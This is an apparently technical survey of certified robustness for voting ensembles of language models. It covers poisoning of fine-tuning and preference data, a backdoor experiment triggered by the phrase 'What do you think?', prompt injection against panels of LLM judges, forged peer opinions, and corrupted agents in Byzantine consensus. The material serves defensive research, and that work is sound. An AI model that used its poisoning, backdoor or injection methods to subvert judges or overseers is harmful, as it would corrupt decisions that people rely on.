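The formula printed in the February 2026 version of the paper can overstate the radius, apparently because it includes the votes that the target already has. For votes of 10, 6, 3 and 3, with the last as the target, the printed formula gives 7. But changing four votes from the first option to the target leaves 6, 6, 3 and 7, so the target wins. The error disappears when the target starts with no votes. If the experiments used the printed formula, some of the validity results below may be too high.

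A validity certificate applies only to the words the designer listed. A certificate against "ammonia" does not cover "vinegar", which also makes a dangerous mixture with bleach. To certify against several harmful outputs, the designer computes a radius for each and takes the smallest.

### From one token to a conversation

To certify a longer reply, Ghitu and Wicker have all the voters choose each token together and then continue from the winning text. If the attacker has too few poisoned examples to change the first token, every voter starts the second token from the same text as it would without the attack, so the second token's certificate applies. The same reasoning holds for each later token in the certified text. The radius for the whole passage is therefore the smallest radius among its tokens.

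For validity, the voters continue from the harmful text itself. The designer gives them "Mix the bleach" and asks how many poisoned examples would make "with" the next word, then gives them "Mix the bleach with" and asks the same about "ammonia". Ghitu and Wicker take the smallest of these numbers here too, which is stricter than necessary for ruling out the complete phrase. One poisoned data set would have to produce every word in the phrase, so the largest number is also a valid lower bound on the poison needed.

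Voting on every token is slow because all the voters must finish one token before any can start the next. It is faster to have each voter write a short phrase and count the whole phrase as one vote. With phrases of five tokens, checking a harmful text takes a fifth as many rounds. However, longer phrases split the vote more, because two voters may express the same meaning in different words.

In tests with five-token phrases, later phrases were more stable than earlier ones. Ghitu and Wicker found that the voters tended to converge on the same stock refusal. Such agreement gives a large certificate, but the refusal may be of little use to the person who asked.

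An attack may also have to make the model repeat its dangerous advice when the user asks a follow-up question such as "Are you sure?" Ghitu and Wicker consider several prompts together and assume the attacker must use the same set of poisoned examples for all of them, as in the collective certificates that Chen and colleagues developed for ordinary classification.

The method as printed contains two errors. The program finds the largest share of prompts that the attacker can change, but the theorem treats that share as the safe share, which is actually the remainder. A constraint in the program also limits the attacker to voters that already choose the harmful target, while the proof excludes those voters. The experiments grouped 100 separate test prompts at a time, so they do not show how the method performs in real conversations.

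### Certified tool calls

Ghitu and Wicker's largest test was on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling other software. A poisoned agent might call the wrong tool, such as one that sends a payment. They divided 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 parts of 100 examples. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on each part. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

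| | All layers adapted | Last three layers adapted | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tool | 67% | 54% | 40% |
| Median validity radius | 249 | 163 | – |
| Time per query on one GPU | about 150 seconds | about 25 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

In this test, every other valid tool call counted as harmful. The median radius of 249 is therefore the number of poisoned examples, 0.5% of the training data, needed to make the agent call some other valid tool. An attacker might need fewer to make the agent produce a faulty call that does nothing. Altering an example counts twice, so the median covers about 124 altered examples.

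With 500 voters, the radius can hardly exceed 250, so the typical vote was almost unanimous. The problem with the printed formula probably makes little difference here, because most of the other tools would have had no votes, and for a tool with no votes the formula gives a radius of 249 only when at least 497 voters agree.

The agent chose the right tool in 67% of the test cases, and the certificate does not show whether a given choice was right. At least half of the cases had a radius of 249 or more, so at least 17% had both a correct choice and a radius that large. The true share is probably much higher, but it can't be calculated from these two figures.

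The 150 seconds comes from running the 500 voters one after another on a single graphics processor. Ghitu and Wicker point out that running them all at once would bring the time back to 0.3 seconds but would take a great deal of hardware. Training and deploying the whole system took less than two hours on one processor.

### Certified preference tuning

The second set of tests concerned preference tuning, in which developers train a model on pairs of replies, with one marked as better. Ghitu and Wicker divided Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, a public collection of such pairs, into 20 parts. They tuned three models on each part and certified the replies to test prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the first token was certified. The run-off column uses Rezaei and colleagues' two-round vote.

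| Model | Poisoned examples | First token cannot change, plain vote | First token cannot change, run-off | First token cannot become the harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 1 | 94.6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMo-1B | 5 | 70.2% | 96.3% | 99.1% |
| OLMo-1B | 9 | 45.5% | 62.0% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | 1 | 86.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma2-2B | 5 | 45.2% | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Gemma2-2B | 9 | 9.6% | 42.4% | 26.2% |
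| Qwen1.5-4B | 1 | 91.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 5 | 67.4% | 94.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 9 | 22.5% | 53.9% | 38.6% |

The run-off helped far more here than on images, where it added at most a few percentage points, probably because language models often have several suitable opening words to choose from. Voters that split their first choices among those words can still agree when only two remain.

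The first token matters because many attacks work by replacing an opening such as "Sorry" with "Sure". Few stability guarantees extended much beyond that token. Against five poisoned examples, the plain vote certified an average of one to two tokens as unchanged, and the run-off certified three to five. Against one poisoned example, the run-off certified about eight.

Validity could be certified for longer. Ghitu and Wicker counted as harmful the replies that the data marked as helpful but possibly unsafe. In a deliberately severe test, they assumed the model had already written the beginning of such a reply and asked whether poisoning could make it continue. The average certified length was 18 to 22 tokens against five poisoned examples and 8 or 9 tokens against nine examples.

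Treating 100 prompts together greatly increased the validity figures. Against nine poisoned examples, the certified share of first tokens rose from 26.2% to 95.5% for Gemma2-2B and from 54.8% to 99.0% for OLMo-1B. First-token stability rose by less than ten percentage points in every case. An attacker with many different harmful targets may find it much harder to choose one set of voters to corrupt that works for all of them. But the printed program has the errors described above, so the validity gains need to be checked with a corrected version.

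Ghitu and Wicker also tried an attack far larger than any certificate could cover. They poisoned 10% of the preference data so that the models would mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?". For OLMo-1B and Tesla, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against the vote of 20. It succeeded less often against the vote for all three models and all four subjects. However, each voter trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000, so the voters may have learned the backdoor less well partly because they trained less.

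### The shared pretrained model

All the voters in these tests began as copies of the same pretrained model. This avoids splitting the pretraining text among hundreds of voters, and a model that already writes well can learn tool calling from 100 examples.

As with bagging on pretrained features, the certificates do not cover poison in the model that all the voters share. If an attacker planted a backdoor in that model before fine-tuning, every copy would inherit it, and all 500 could vote for the attacker's tool. The fine-tuning examples would contain no poison, and the certified radius would still be large. Ghitu and Wicker's guarantee covers only changes to the fine-tuning or preference data, not backdoor triggers or malicious prompts.

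RobustRAG also depends on a single model. It separates passages into groups, but the same model answers from each group and writes the final reply, so a fault in that model can affect every vote.

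## What is guaranteed when separate judges or models cast the votes?

Suppose the mail service replaces its nine filters with nine language-model judges from nine companies. Every judge reads the same message and votes "spam" or "legitimate". The attacker can now take over a vote directly, by bribing a company, breaking into its server or slipping an instruction into one judge's prompt. The same counting rule applies, but the corruption budget is now a number of voters. If the attacker controls at most *f* voters, and the rest vote as they would have without the attack, a lead of more than 2*f* votes protects the verdict, however the system breaks ties. Seven votes to two is a lead of five, so taking over any two judges cannot change the result.

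The service often has to count votes without knowing whether an attack has already happened. For this case, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* that if the winner leads by more than *f* votes, it also has the most votes among the honest voters, those the attacker does not control. At worst, all *f* corrupted votes went to the winner, and it stays ahead without them. A vote of 7 to 2 therefore allows for four corrupted judges, since at least three honest judges must have voted "spam" and at most two "legitimate". With a lead of *f* or less, the honest voters might be tied or prefer the other answer.

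The two thresholds differ because most honest judges can support a verdict that the panel would not have reached without corruption. If four of the seven "spam" votes are corrupt, the five honest judges favour "spam" by 3 to 2. But without corruption, those four judges might all have voted "legitimate", and the panel would then have delivered the message by 6 to 3. To show that corruption has not changed the panel's verdict, the service needs the larger lead.

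Both rules depend on four conditions:

- The attacker controls no more than *f* voters.
- Honest voters do not change their votes in response to corrupted ones.
- Whoever counts the votes receives them unaltered and counts them correctly.
- The counter can tell when two voters have given the same verdict.

The votes cannot show whether the limit on *f* holds. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the number of compromised agents can grow while a system is running, as malicious instructions spread between agents or a corrupted component reaches more of them, so a limit that was right for one message may be wrong for the next. Within a single count, the counting rule takes the honest votes as cast, random or not, and needs only a limit on how many votes the attacker controls at that moment. The survey's conclusion that classical guarantees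 do not apply to networks of language-model agents, partly because their outputs are random, is therefore too strong here.

Randomness matters more if the service wants a second panel to reach the same verdict. In *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems*, Lago, Castellana and Nemše (2026) study how reliably a small panel reproduces the decision of the larger population it comes from, and they stress that a reproducible verdict need not be true. They also reject any single safe percentage of corrupted evaluators. Suppose 60 of 100 evaluators would accept an answer and an attacker makes ten of the 100 reject it. If the ten are random, about six of them would have accepted, so support falls to about 54, but if the attacker can choose ten supporters, it falls to 50.

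### Majority, quorum and veto rules

A panel that makes yes-or-no decisions does not have to use a simple majority. Suppose nine judges decide whether a company's software may send a payment, and the payment goes through if at least *k* of them approve. The choice of *k* determines which mistake an attacker can force more easily. The table shows how many judges he must control to overrule all the honest ones:

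| Approvals required | To send a payment that every honest judge rejects | To block a payment that every honest judge approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 of 9 (majority) | 5 | 5 |
| 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 of 9 (each judge has a veto) | 9 | 1 |

If a payment requires approval from *k* of *n* judges, it takes *k* corrupted judges to force a wrongful payment and *n* − *k* + 1 to force a wrongful refusal. These numbers add up to *n* + 1, so requiring one more approval raises the first by one and lowers the second by one. Requiring all *n* approvals gives every judge a veto. This makes sense when a bad payment is irreversible and a delay does little harm, but it lets a single corrupted judge stop every payment.

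An attacker needs to corrupt fewer judges if the honest ones disagree. Under the seven-of-nine rule, two corrupted judges can send a payment if five of the seven honest judges approve it, and can block a payment if just one honest judge rejects it.

The same count gives a certificate for a particular vote. If *a* judges approve and the payment goes through, the decision survives *a* − *k* changed votes. If the payment is refused, the decision survives *k* − 1 − *a*. With seven approvals, the payment goes through under both rules, and the decision withstands two corrupted judges under the majority rule and none under the seven-of-nine rule. With two approvals, the payment is refused under both rules, and the decision withstands two corrupted judges under the majority rule and four under the seven-of-nine rule.

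### Sources that reach several votes

Nine judges sold by nine companies can still share many parts. Several companies may have adapted the same base model or trained on the same data, and the mail service may send all nine judges the same instructions. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) says that several agents can be steered towards the same mistake, for example by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, or by shared errors in training data. A designer should therefore count the sources an attacker could corrupt and list the votes each one could affect.

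Suppose judges 1 to 7 vote "spam" and judges 8 and 9 vote "legitimate". The map might look like this:

| Corrupted source | Judges it reaches | Worst tally, "spam" to "legitimate" |
|---|---|---|
| Company that runs judge 7 | 7 | 6 to 3 |
| Training data shared by three judges | 4, 5 and 8 | 5 to 4 |
| Base model shared by three judges | 1, 2 and 3 | 4 to 5 |
| Instructions that the service sends to every judge | all nine | 0 to 9 |
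| The message itself | all nine | 0 to 9 |

A vote of 7 to 2 withstands two corrupted judges but not one corrupted base model, which has a spread of 3.

Corrupting the shared training data also affects three judges, but judge 8 already votes "legitimate", so the attacker gains only two votes. If he also corrupts the company that runs judge 7, he controls three "spam" votes and wins 5 to 4. The damage scores from Finite Aggregation also take into account how the affected judges already vote. To certify the panel against two corrupted sources, a designer can check every pair, or add the two highest damage scores, which is quicker but more cautious.

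A certificate of this kind depends on the map being accurate. If two companies do not disclose that they use the same base model, the service will count one source as two and may certify a verdict that a single attack can overturn.

The spammer does not need to corrupt any company, because every judge reads his message and he can put instructions to the judges in it. Some judges may ignore them, but no counting argument limits how many will follow them. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) found that such attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against one vulnerable judge and 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven different models, but this reduction is not a guarantee. To restore a provable limit, the service would have to show each judge only part of the message, as in the votes over pixels and words described earlier.

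### Voting over groups of clients

In federated learning, many clients, such as hospitals or phones, train one model together without sharing their data. Each client computes an update from its own data and sends it to a server, which combines the updates. A single malicious client can therefore affect every prediction the model makes.

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the clients into groups, trains a separate model for each group with any existing federated learning method, and takes a majority vote of the models. This is partition aggregation with clients in place of training examples. If each client belongs to only one group, a malicious client can corrupt only one model, however much data it holds and whatever updates it sends.

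Suppose 200 hospitals form 20 groups of ten, and the groups' models classify a scan by 15 votes to 5. With a margin of 10, the counting rule guarantees the result against up to five malicious hospitals if ties go to the original winner. Cao and colleagues also describe a version that samples the clients for each group at random, as bagging does with training examples.

The budget counts clients rather than people. An attacker who can register 50 false clients has a budget of 50, so the certificate is useful only if the server controls who may join.

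### Averaging probabilities

A vote ignores how confident each model is. Some systems instead average the probabilities that all clients give each possible label and choose the label with the highest average. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) analyses this method when an attacker can replace the answers of up to *f* of *n* clients, where *f* < *n*/2. The clients keep their own models, and the attacker may corrupt different clients for each query.

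A version of the counting rule applies even to a plain average of the clients' probabilities. Each probability lies between 0 and 1, so one corrupted client can narrow the gap between two labels' averages by at most 2/*n*. With 17 clients, four corrupted ones can narrow it by at most 8/17, or about 0.47, so they cannot reverse a larger gap.

Dhasade and colleagues use a trimmed mean, which discards the *f* highest and *f* lowest probabilities for each label and averages the rest. They prove that the attacker cannot change the verdict if the gap between the top two labels, in the average of the uncorrupted answers, is at least

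2(√(*κn*/(*n* − *f*)) + √(*f*/(*n* − *f*))) × *σ*

where *κ* = (6*f*/(*n* − 2*f*)) × (1 + *f*/(*n* − 2*f*)). Here *σ* measures how much the clients disagree about the input before any attack. It is the standard deviation of their probabilities for the label on which they differ most.

With 17 clients and four corrupted, the required gap is about 5.6*σ*. If *σ* is 0.05, a gap of 0.28 is enough, compared with 0.47 under the simple bound for a plain average. If *σ* is 0.1, the required gap rises to 0.56, and the plain average has the better bound. The theorem for trimming is therefore most useful when honest clients largely agree. A running server cannot directly check whether the gap is large enough, because the gap and *σ* depend on the uncorrupted answers, and some of the answers it receives may be corrupt.

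The gap matters because an estimate can be very close to the true average and still favour the wrong label. Dhasade and colleagues give an example with three clients. With one choice of numbers, the clients report these probabilities:

| | Label A | Label B | Label C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Client 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Client 3 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| True average | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
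| A nearby estimate | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The estimate is off by only 0.01 for two of the labels, but it changes the verdict from A to B.

They also trained a neural network to combine the clients' answers, exposing it to simulated attacks during training and trimming the answers when it was in use. With four of 17 clients corrupted, the lowest accuracy under five attacks rose from 47.4% for an undefended network to 68.0% on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. Trimming alone reached 67.0%. On CIFAR-10, the lowest accuracy rose from 46.0% to 51.4%. These results were measured only against particular attacks, and a different attack might do more damage.

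### When voters read one another's answers

The counting rule fails if honest voters can respond to corrupted ones. Suppose the nine judges discuss a message before they vote. One corrupted judge can send a false argument to the other eight and so affect all nine votes, including its own. Its spread is therefore nine, and no margin is large enough to certify the verdict.

In *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels*, Shu (2026) tested seven models that compared answers to questions about images. False statements presented as another judge's independent opinion overturned about a third of the models' correct verdicts. The attacker needed to control only the channel that carried opinions between judges, not the judges themselves.

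Shu's defence collects each judge's opinion before the judges confer, then discards any quoted opinion that disagrees with the majority of the other judges' original ones. This blocked 84.9% of the forgeries and wrongly discarded 4.9% of genuine, correct statements. The lesson for designers is to record sealed votes before any discussion. The counting rule applies to those votes even if the judges later discuss the case, as long as the discussion cannot replace them.

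When most voters are corrupt, discussion may still be worth the loss of a certificate. *The Consensus Trap* proves that no rule based only on the final answers can handle both a corrupted minority and a narrow corrupted majority, if it treats all voters and all answers alike. Suppose two of five voters are corrupt and the vote is 3 to 2 for the right answer. A rule that handles this case must choose the answer with three votes more than half the time. If three voters are corrupt and the vote is 3 to 2 for the wrong answer, the same rule chooses the wrong answer more than half the time, because only the names of the answers have changed.

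The reasons behind the answers can distinguish them. *The Consensus Trap* proposes a method in which five agents take turns extending one shared chain of reasoning by up to 100 tokens, so an honest agent can correct a mistake before the group reaches an answer. The system produces five such chains and takes a vote on their answers. In the experiments, corrupted agents received a private message recommending a particular wrong answer. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with a vote of agents that worked alone, averaged across five models and six sets of reasoning problems. In the debate, the agents read one another's complete answers, revised their own and then voted.

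| Method | One or two of five agents corrupted | Three or four of five corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reasoning | +0.1 points | +25.1 points |
| Debate | −5.2 points | +4.0 points |

When three of five agents based on Llama-3.3-70B were corrupt, shared reasoning raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 19.4% to 87.6%. When only a minority of agents were corrupt, the average change was near zero, but some losses were large. For one model with two corrupted agents, accuracy on a set of algebra questions fell from 81.2% to 64.1%.

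The theory behind shared reasoning gives a condition for progress, not a certificate. Honest agents must, on average, improve the reasoning by more than corrupted agents damage it. This condition held in a test on 32 questions with two honest and three corrupted agents. But the corrupted agents in these experiments followed a fixed instruction, and an attacker who planned replies to defeat each correction might do more damage. The questions also had checkable answers, which probably makes it easier for an honest agent to expose a mistake.

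### Counting without a trusted counter

So far, one trusted counter has received every vote. Suppose instead that two mail servers each count the votes themselves. Eight honest judges split 4 to 4, and the ninth, which is corrupt, sends "spam" to one server and "legitimate" to the other. Each server counts a valid majority of 5 to 4, but one blocks the message and the other delivers it. A single counter would have received only one vote from the ninth judge and reached a single verdict.

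Byzantine agreement is the problem of making honest parties reach the same decision when corrupted parties may lie, stay silent or send different messages to different recipients. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) states the classical result that if *n* parties all communicate with one another and *f* of them are corrupt, an algorithm can guarantee agreement only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1.

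This number comes from counting signatures. Suppose a verdict becomes final when 2*f* + 1 voters have signed it. At most *f* of the signers are corrupt, so at least *f* + 1 are honest. The corrupt voters may refuse to sign, so the other *n* − *f* must be able to supply all 2*f* + 1 signatures, which requires *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. When *n* is exactly 3*f* + 1, any two sets of 2*f* + 1 signers share at least *f* + 1 members. At least one of these is honest and signs only one verdict, so two conflicting verdicts cannot both become final.

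Nine judges can therefore reach agreement when two are corrupted, but tolerating three corrupted judges would require a panel of ten. If a trusted counter tallies the votes, the same nine judges can tolerate four corrupted members, provided the five honest ones all agree. The limit also depends on the network. Xu and colleagues describe 3*f* + 1 as the exact threshold when nobody knows in advance how long messages may take. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) relies on an honest majority, assuming a known maximum delay and a broadcast protocol that prevents a sender from giving different recipients different messages.

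Jo and Park's system also has no leader. In earlier systems, a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it, so a series of corrupted leaders can delay a decision, and a majority may accept a mediocre proposal when a better one exists. In Jo and Park's system, some agents write answers at the same time and others score all of them. The system combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the score vectors. A corrupted minority cannot move this point arbitrarily far, but as in the three-client example above, a small error in the combined scores can still change which answer comes first.

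### Certified agreement on written verdicts

Signatures require identical content, but two honest language models rarely explain a verdict in the same words. Xu and colleagues built a protocol to handle this and tested it on 50 claims with ten agents, two of them corrupt. Each agent decided whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient, and wrote its reasons. If at least five agents chose the same label and their reasons were similar enough, the protocol certified both the label and a numerical summary of the reasons. Otherwise it certified only the label, or nothing.

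In one test, the eight honest agents voted 5 to 3 for "insufficient". The two corrupted agents voted "supports", which produced a 5–5 tie, and the tie-break rule favoured "supports". The protocol certified the wrong verdict with five valid signatures. The signatures proved that at least three honest agents had chosen "supports", but not that most honest agents had.

Requiring a minimum lead prevents this, but the protocol then reaches fewer decisions. The table shows the percentage of claims on which it certified a verdict. In the harder test, the corrupted agents could read the honest answers before submitting their own.

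| Lead required | Corrupted agents answer without seeing the others | Corrupted agents see the honest answers first |
|---|---|---|
| As first built | 90% | 92% |
| 1 vote | 88% | 92% |
| 2 votes | 86% | 84% |
| 3 votes | 72% | 64% |

Only a lead of at least three votes, one more than the number of corrupted agents, guarantees that the verdict has the most honest support. These tests produced no wrong verdicts when the lead was one or two, but 50 claims are too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent.

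Comparing the reasons did not let the protocol certify any more verdicts. Xu and colleagues prove that if more than (*n* + *f*)/2 agents agree in both label and meaning, the label's lead must exceed *f*. A plain count of labels would therefore have certified the same verdict. With ten agents and two corrupt, for example, at least seven must agree. The other three can give a rival at most three votes, so the lead is at least four.

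Corrupted agents were also hard to detect when they chose the honest verdict but gave misleading reasons. Honest agents explained themselves in such different ways that the misleading texts often lay closer to the centre of the group than some honest ones did. A simpler test based on the words used caught between 38% and 80% of these attacks, while a trained model of meaning caught at most 8%. In a pilot on eight tasks, a stricter answer format made the honest answers about 20 times less spread out, which made it much harder for a misleading answer to pass as honest. A designer who wants verdicts that a program can compare should therefore restrict the form of the answer before trying to measure its meaning.

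### Proofs and measurements for language-model agents

Classical theorems assume that honest parties follow the algorithm exactly, but language models that receive the rules only as a prompt often do not. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a number, with no reason to prefer one over another. Across hundreds of simulations, the agents did not reliably agree even when none was corrupt, and larger groups did worse. Most failures were timeouts or stalled discussions, rather than agreement on a value an attacker had corrupted.

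*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* also reports failures among prompted agents in groups large enough to meet the 3*f* + 1 condition. Agreement returned when the researchers passed the agents' values through classical filters, which remove extreme values before an agent updates its own. These filters are ordinary code, which can supply a guarantee that a prompt cannot. When each agent could communicate with only some of the others, a local version of the filter improved agreement.

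*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar filter to written answers. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers, discards up to *F* of those it scores below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. If no agent has more than *F* unreliable neighbours and the network has enough well-placed connections, discarding messages cannot split the network into isolated groups. Under the same conditions, every answer a reliable agent keeps scores at least as high, by that agent's own scoring, as the lowest-scored answer from a reliable agent. But the scores come from a language model, so a persuasive wrong answer can pass the filter, and the theorems do not guarantee that the final answer is correct.

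The evidence on accuracy comes from experiments with seven or nine agents and one kind of attack, in which corrupted agents repeated weak answers and claimed complete confidence in them. One test on competition mathematics grouped four honest agents using GPT-5.6 Sol with three corrupted ones. Under an earlier method that relied on each agent's stated confidence, the honest agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 10%. With the filter of Lee and colleagues, it fell to 93%. But the four honest agents were a majority and had answered every problem correctly before exchanging any messages, so a trusted count of all seven first answers would have been right every time.

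## Which guarantees need independent voters?

Advice on building a panel usually calls for independent judges, but the word covers four different properties, and each supports a different guarantee. For the mail service's nine judges, it could mean any of these:

- Separate corruption: whatever corrupts one judge cannot change another judge's vote.
- Independent draws: a random number generator picks each voter, or the data it sees, without regard to the other picks.
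- Independent errors: learning that one judge is wrong about a message does not change the chance that another is wrong about it.
- Independent compromise: learning that an attacker controls one judge does not change the chance that he controls another.

A panel can have one of these properties and lack the rest. Nine judges from nine companies might all mistake the same invoice for spam, even though no single break-in could compromise more than one of them. A panel whose judges make unrelated mistakes might still run on one server, where a single break-in could compromise every judge.

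### Agreement makes a certificate larger

The counting rule needs only separate corruption. Correlated errors cannot make a certificate invalid, because the rule's proof involves no probabilities, and they can even make the certificate larger.

Suppose five voters each misjudge 10% of messages, and one corrupted item can change only one vote. The table compares voters that err independently with voters that always give the same answer as one another:

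| Vote | Certified radius | Share of messages, independent errors | Share of messages, identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 2 | 59.05% | 100% |
| 4 to 1 | 1 | 32.85% | 0% |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | 8.10% | 0% |

With identical voters, every message gets the largest possible certificate, including the 10% that all the voters get wrong. With independent errors, the majority is wrong on only 0.86% of messages, and almost all of those wrong verdicts are 3 to 2, with a radius of zero. Levine and Feizi saw a mild form of this on MNIST, where a shared random seed made the vote slightly less accurate and the typical radius slightly larger.

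### The Condorcet jury theorem

The claim that a majority is probably right has a different basis, a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it in modern form. A group chooses between two answers by majority vote, one answer is correct, and two premises hold:

- Whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether the others are.
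- Every voter has the same probability of being right, and it exceeds one half.

The probability that the majority is right then rises towards 1 as the group grows through odd sizes, which avoid ties. The votes behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, so in a large group the share of correct votes tends to be close to the coin's bias, which is above one half.

With five voters who each err 10% of the time, the majority errs when three, four or five of them do:

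10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

If five independent voters each err 10% of the time, their majority errs 0.86% of the time. With three voters the figure is 2.8%, and with nine it is 0.09%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gives a general bound. If each of *k* independent voters errs with probability *p*, below one half, the majority errs with probability at most exp(−2*k*(½ − *p*)²). For 51 voters who each err 10% of the time, the bound is about one in 12 million.

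Equal skill matters too. If one judge is right 95% of the time and the service adds two who are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote of the three is right only 81.6% of the time, even if they err independently. The service would do better to ask the first judge alone.

Independence is the harder premise to meet. Sealed votes stop judges from influencing one another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the votes of people who never interact can still have common causes. The judges may read the same misleading evidence, have learned the same concepts, or work under the same distracting conditions. They then tend to be right or wrong together. If one judge is wrong, for example, the message may be deceptive, which makes the others more likely to be wrong too.

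### The worst case without independence

The majority's error rate can be bounded even without knowing how the voters' errors are related. Five voters who each err on 10% of messages make an average of 0.5 errors per message. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least three voters are wrong. If the majority is wrong on a share *x* of messages, the average number of errors per message is therefore at least 3*x*, so *x* cannot exceed 0.5/3, or about 16.7%.

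*Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024) states the general result for procedures that each output a set of plausible values. A set that misses the true value counts as a wrong vote. If the number of voters *k* is odd and each voter errs with probability at most *p*, the majority errs with probability at most *pk*/⌈*k*/2⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

They also describe a joint distribution that reaches the bound. On one message in six, exactly three of the five voters err, with each of the ten possible trios equally likely, and on the other messages nobody errs. Each voter belongs to six of the ten trios, so it errs on 6/10 of 1/6 of the messages, which is 10%. Errors occur only in threes, the fewest that can make the majority wrong, so the majority is wrong as often as the voters' 10% error rates allow.

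| How the five voters' errors fall | Majority wrong |
|---|---|
| Each voter errs on a different tenth of the messages | 0% |
| Independently | 0.86% |
| All on the same messages | 10% |
| In trios, on one message in six | 16.7% |

All four panels have the same individual error rates, so a designer who has measured only those rates cannot tell the panels apart. Adding voters also weakens the guarantee, because the error bound rises from 10% for one voter to 15% for three and 18% for nine, and approaches 20% as the panel grows.

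A stricter voting rule can lower the bound for one kind of mistake. If a wrong verdict requires *m* wrong votes, its probability is at most *pk*/*m*. Suppose each of the nine judges who approve payments errs on 10% of good payments and 10% of bad ones. If a payment needs seven approvals, a bad one goes through at most 12.9% of the time, since seven judges must err. Three wrong rejections are enough to block a good one, so good payments are refused at most 30% of the time.

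### Independent compromise

The same arithmetic applies to attacks. A certificate may hold with up to two corrupted judges, but the assumption that an attacker controls no more than two is usually justified by arguing that compromise is rare and that one compromise does not lead to others.

If an attacker has a 10% chance of controlling each of five voters, his chance of controlling a majority is 0.86% if the compromises are independent and 10% if one break-in gives him all five. It is at most 16.7% under any form of dependence. With nine judges, the same 10% chance for each, and a certificate that tolerates two corrupted judges, the chance that he controls three or more is 5.3% under independence and could be as high as 30% without it.

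*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999), an influential design for agreement among computers, assumes that machines fail independently. To make this plausible under attack, Castro and Liskov say that the machines should run different versions of the service code and operating system, and that each should have its own root password and administrator. The assumption covers only how the attacker takes over machines, and he may still coordinate the ones he controls.

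These measures remove particular shared weaknesses, but they do not establish the 10% figure. A judge's error rate can be measured on past messages, but an attacker chooses when to compromise the judges. He may leave the panel alone for a year and attack only when his own message arrives, so a low average rate of compromise is weak evidence about the messages that matter most to him.

### The effective number of votes

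In most panels, the voters' errors are somewhere between independent and identical. The effective number of votes, which is derived from the variance of a sum, is a common summary of where a panel falls in that range.

Let *X<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if voter *i* errs and 0 otherwise. Its variance is *v* = *p*(1 − *p*). Let *ρ* be the correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The variance of the sum of *k* such variables consists of *k* variances, each equal to *v*, and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, each equal to *ρv*:

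Var(*X*<sub>1</sub> + … + *X<sub>k</sub>*) = *kv* + *k*(*k* − 1)*ρv* = *kv*(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the share of wrong votes, *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)/*k*. For *m* independent voters this variance would be *v*/*m*. The two are equal when

*m* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.25 are therefore equivalent to 9/3 = 3 independent ones by this measure. As *k* grows, *m* approaches 1/*ρ*, which is 4 here, so a panel of such judges is never equivalent to more than four independent ones, however large it is. Survey statisticians use the same formula, named after Leslie Kish, for samples whose members resemble one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies it to panels of language-model judges.

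The formula also shows how related models can distort a count. If five of the nine judges come from one family and their errors have a correlation of 0.75, together they are worth 1.25 independent votes, but they still cast five and can outvote the other four. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) proposes combining each family's votes into one answer, then holding a vote among the families. Bugaud expects this to help when errors are more alike within families than between them, family sizes are unequal and every family is right more than half the time. If one family is worse than chance, giving it an equal say can reduce accuracy by more than the correction improves it.

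A variance does not determine how often the majority is wrong. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, listed every way in which three voters could each be right on exactly six of ten items. In three of those cases, every pair of voters is jointly right on four items and jointly wrong on two, so every pair has the same error correlation, 1/6, and the panel has 2.25 effective votes:

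| All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 items | 0 | 6 | 0 | 40% |
| 3 items | 3 | 3 | 1 | 60% |
| 2 items | 6 | 0 | 2 | 80% |

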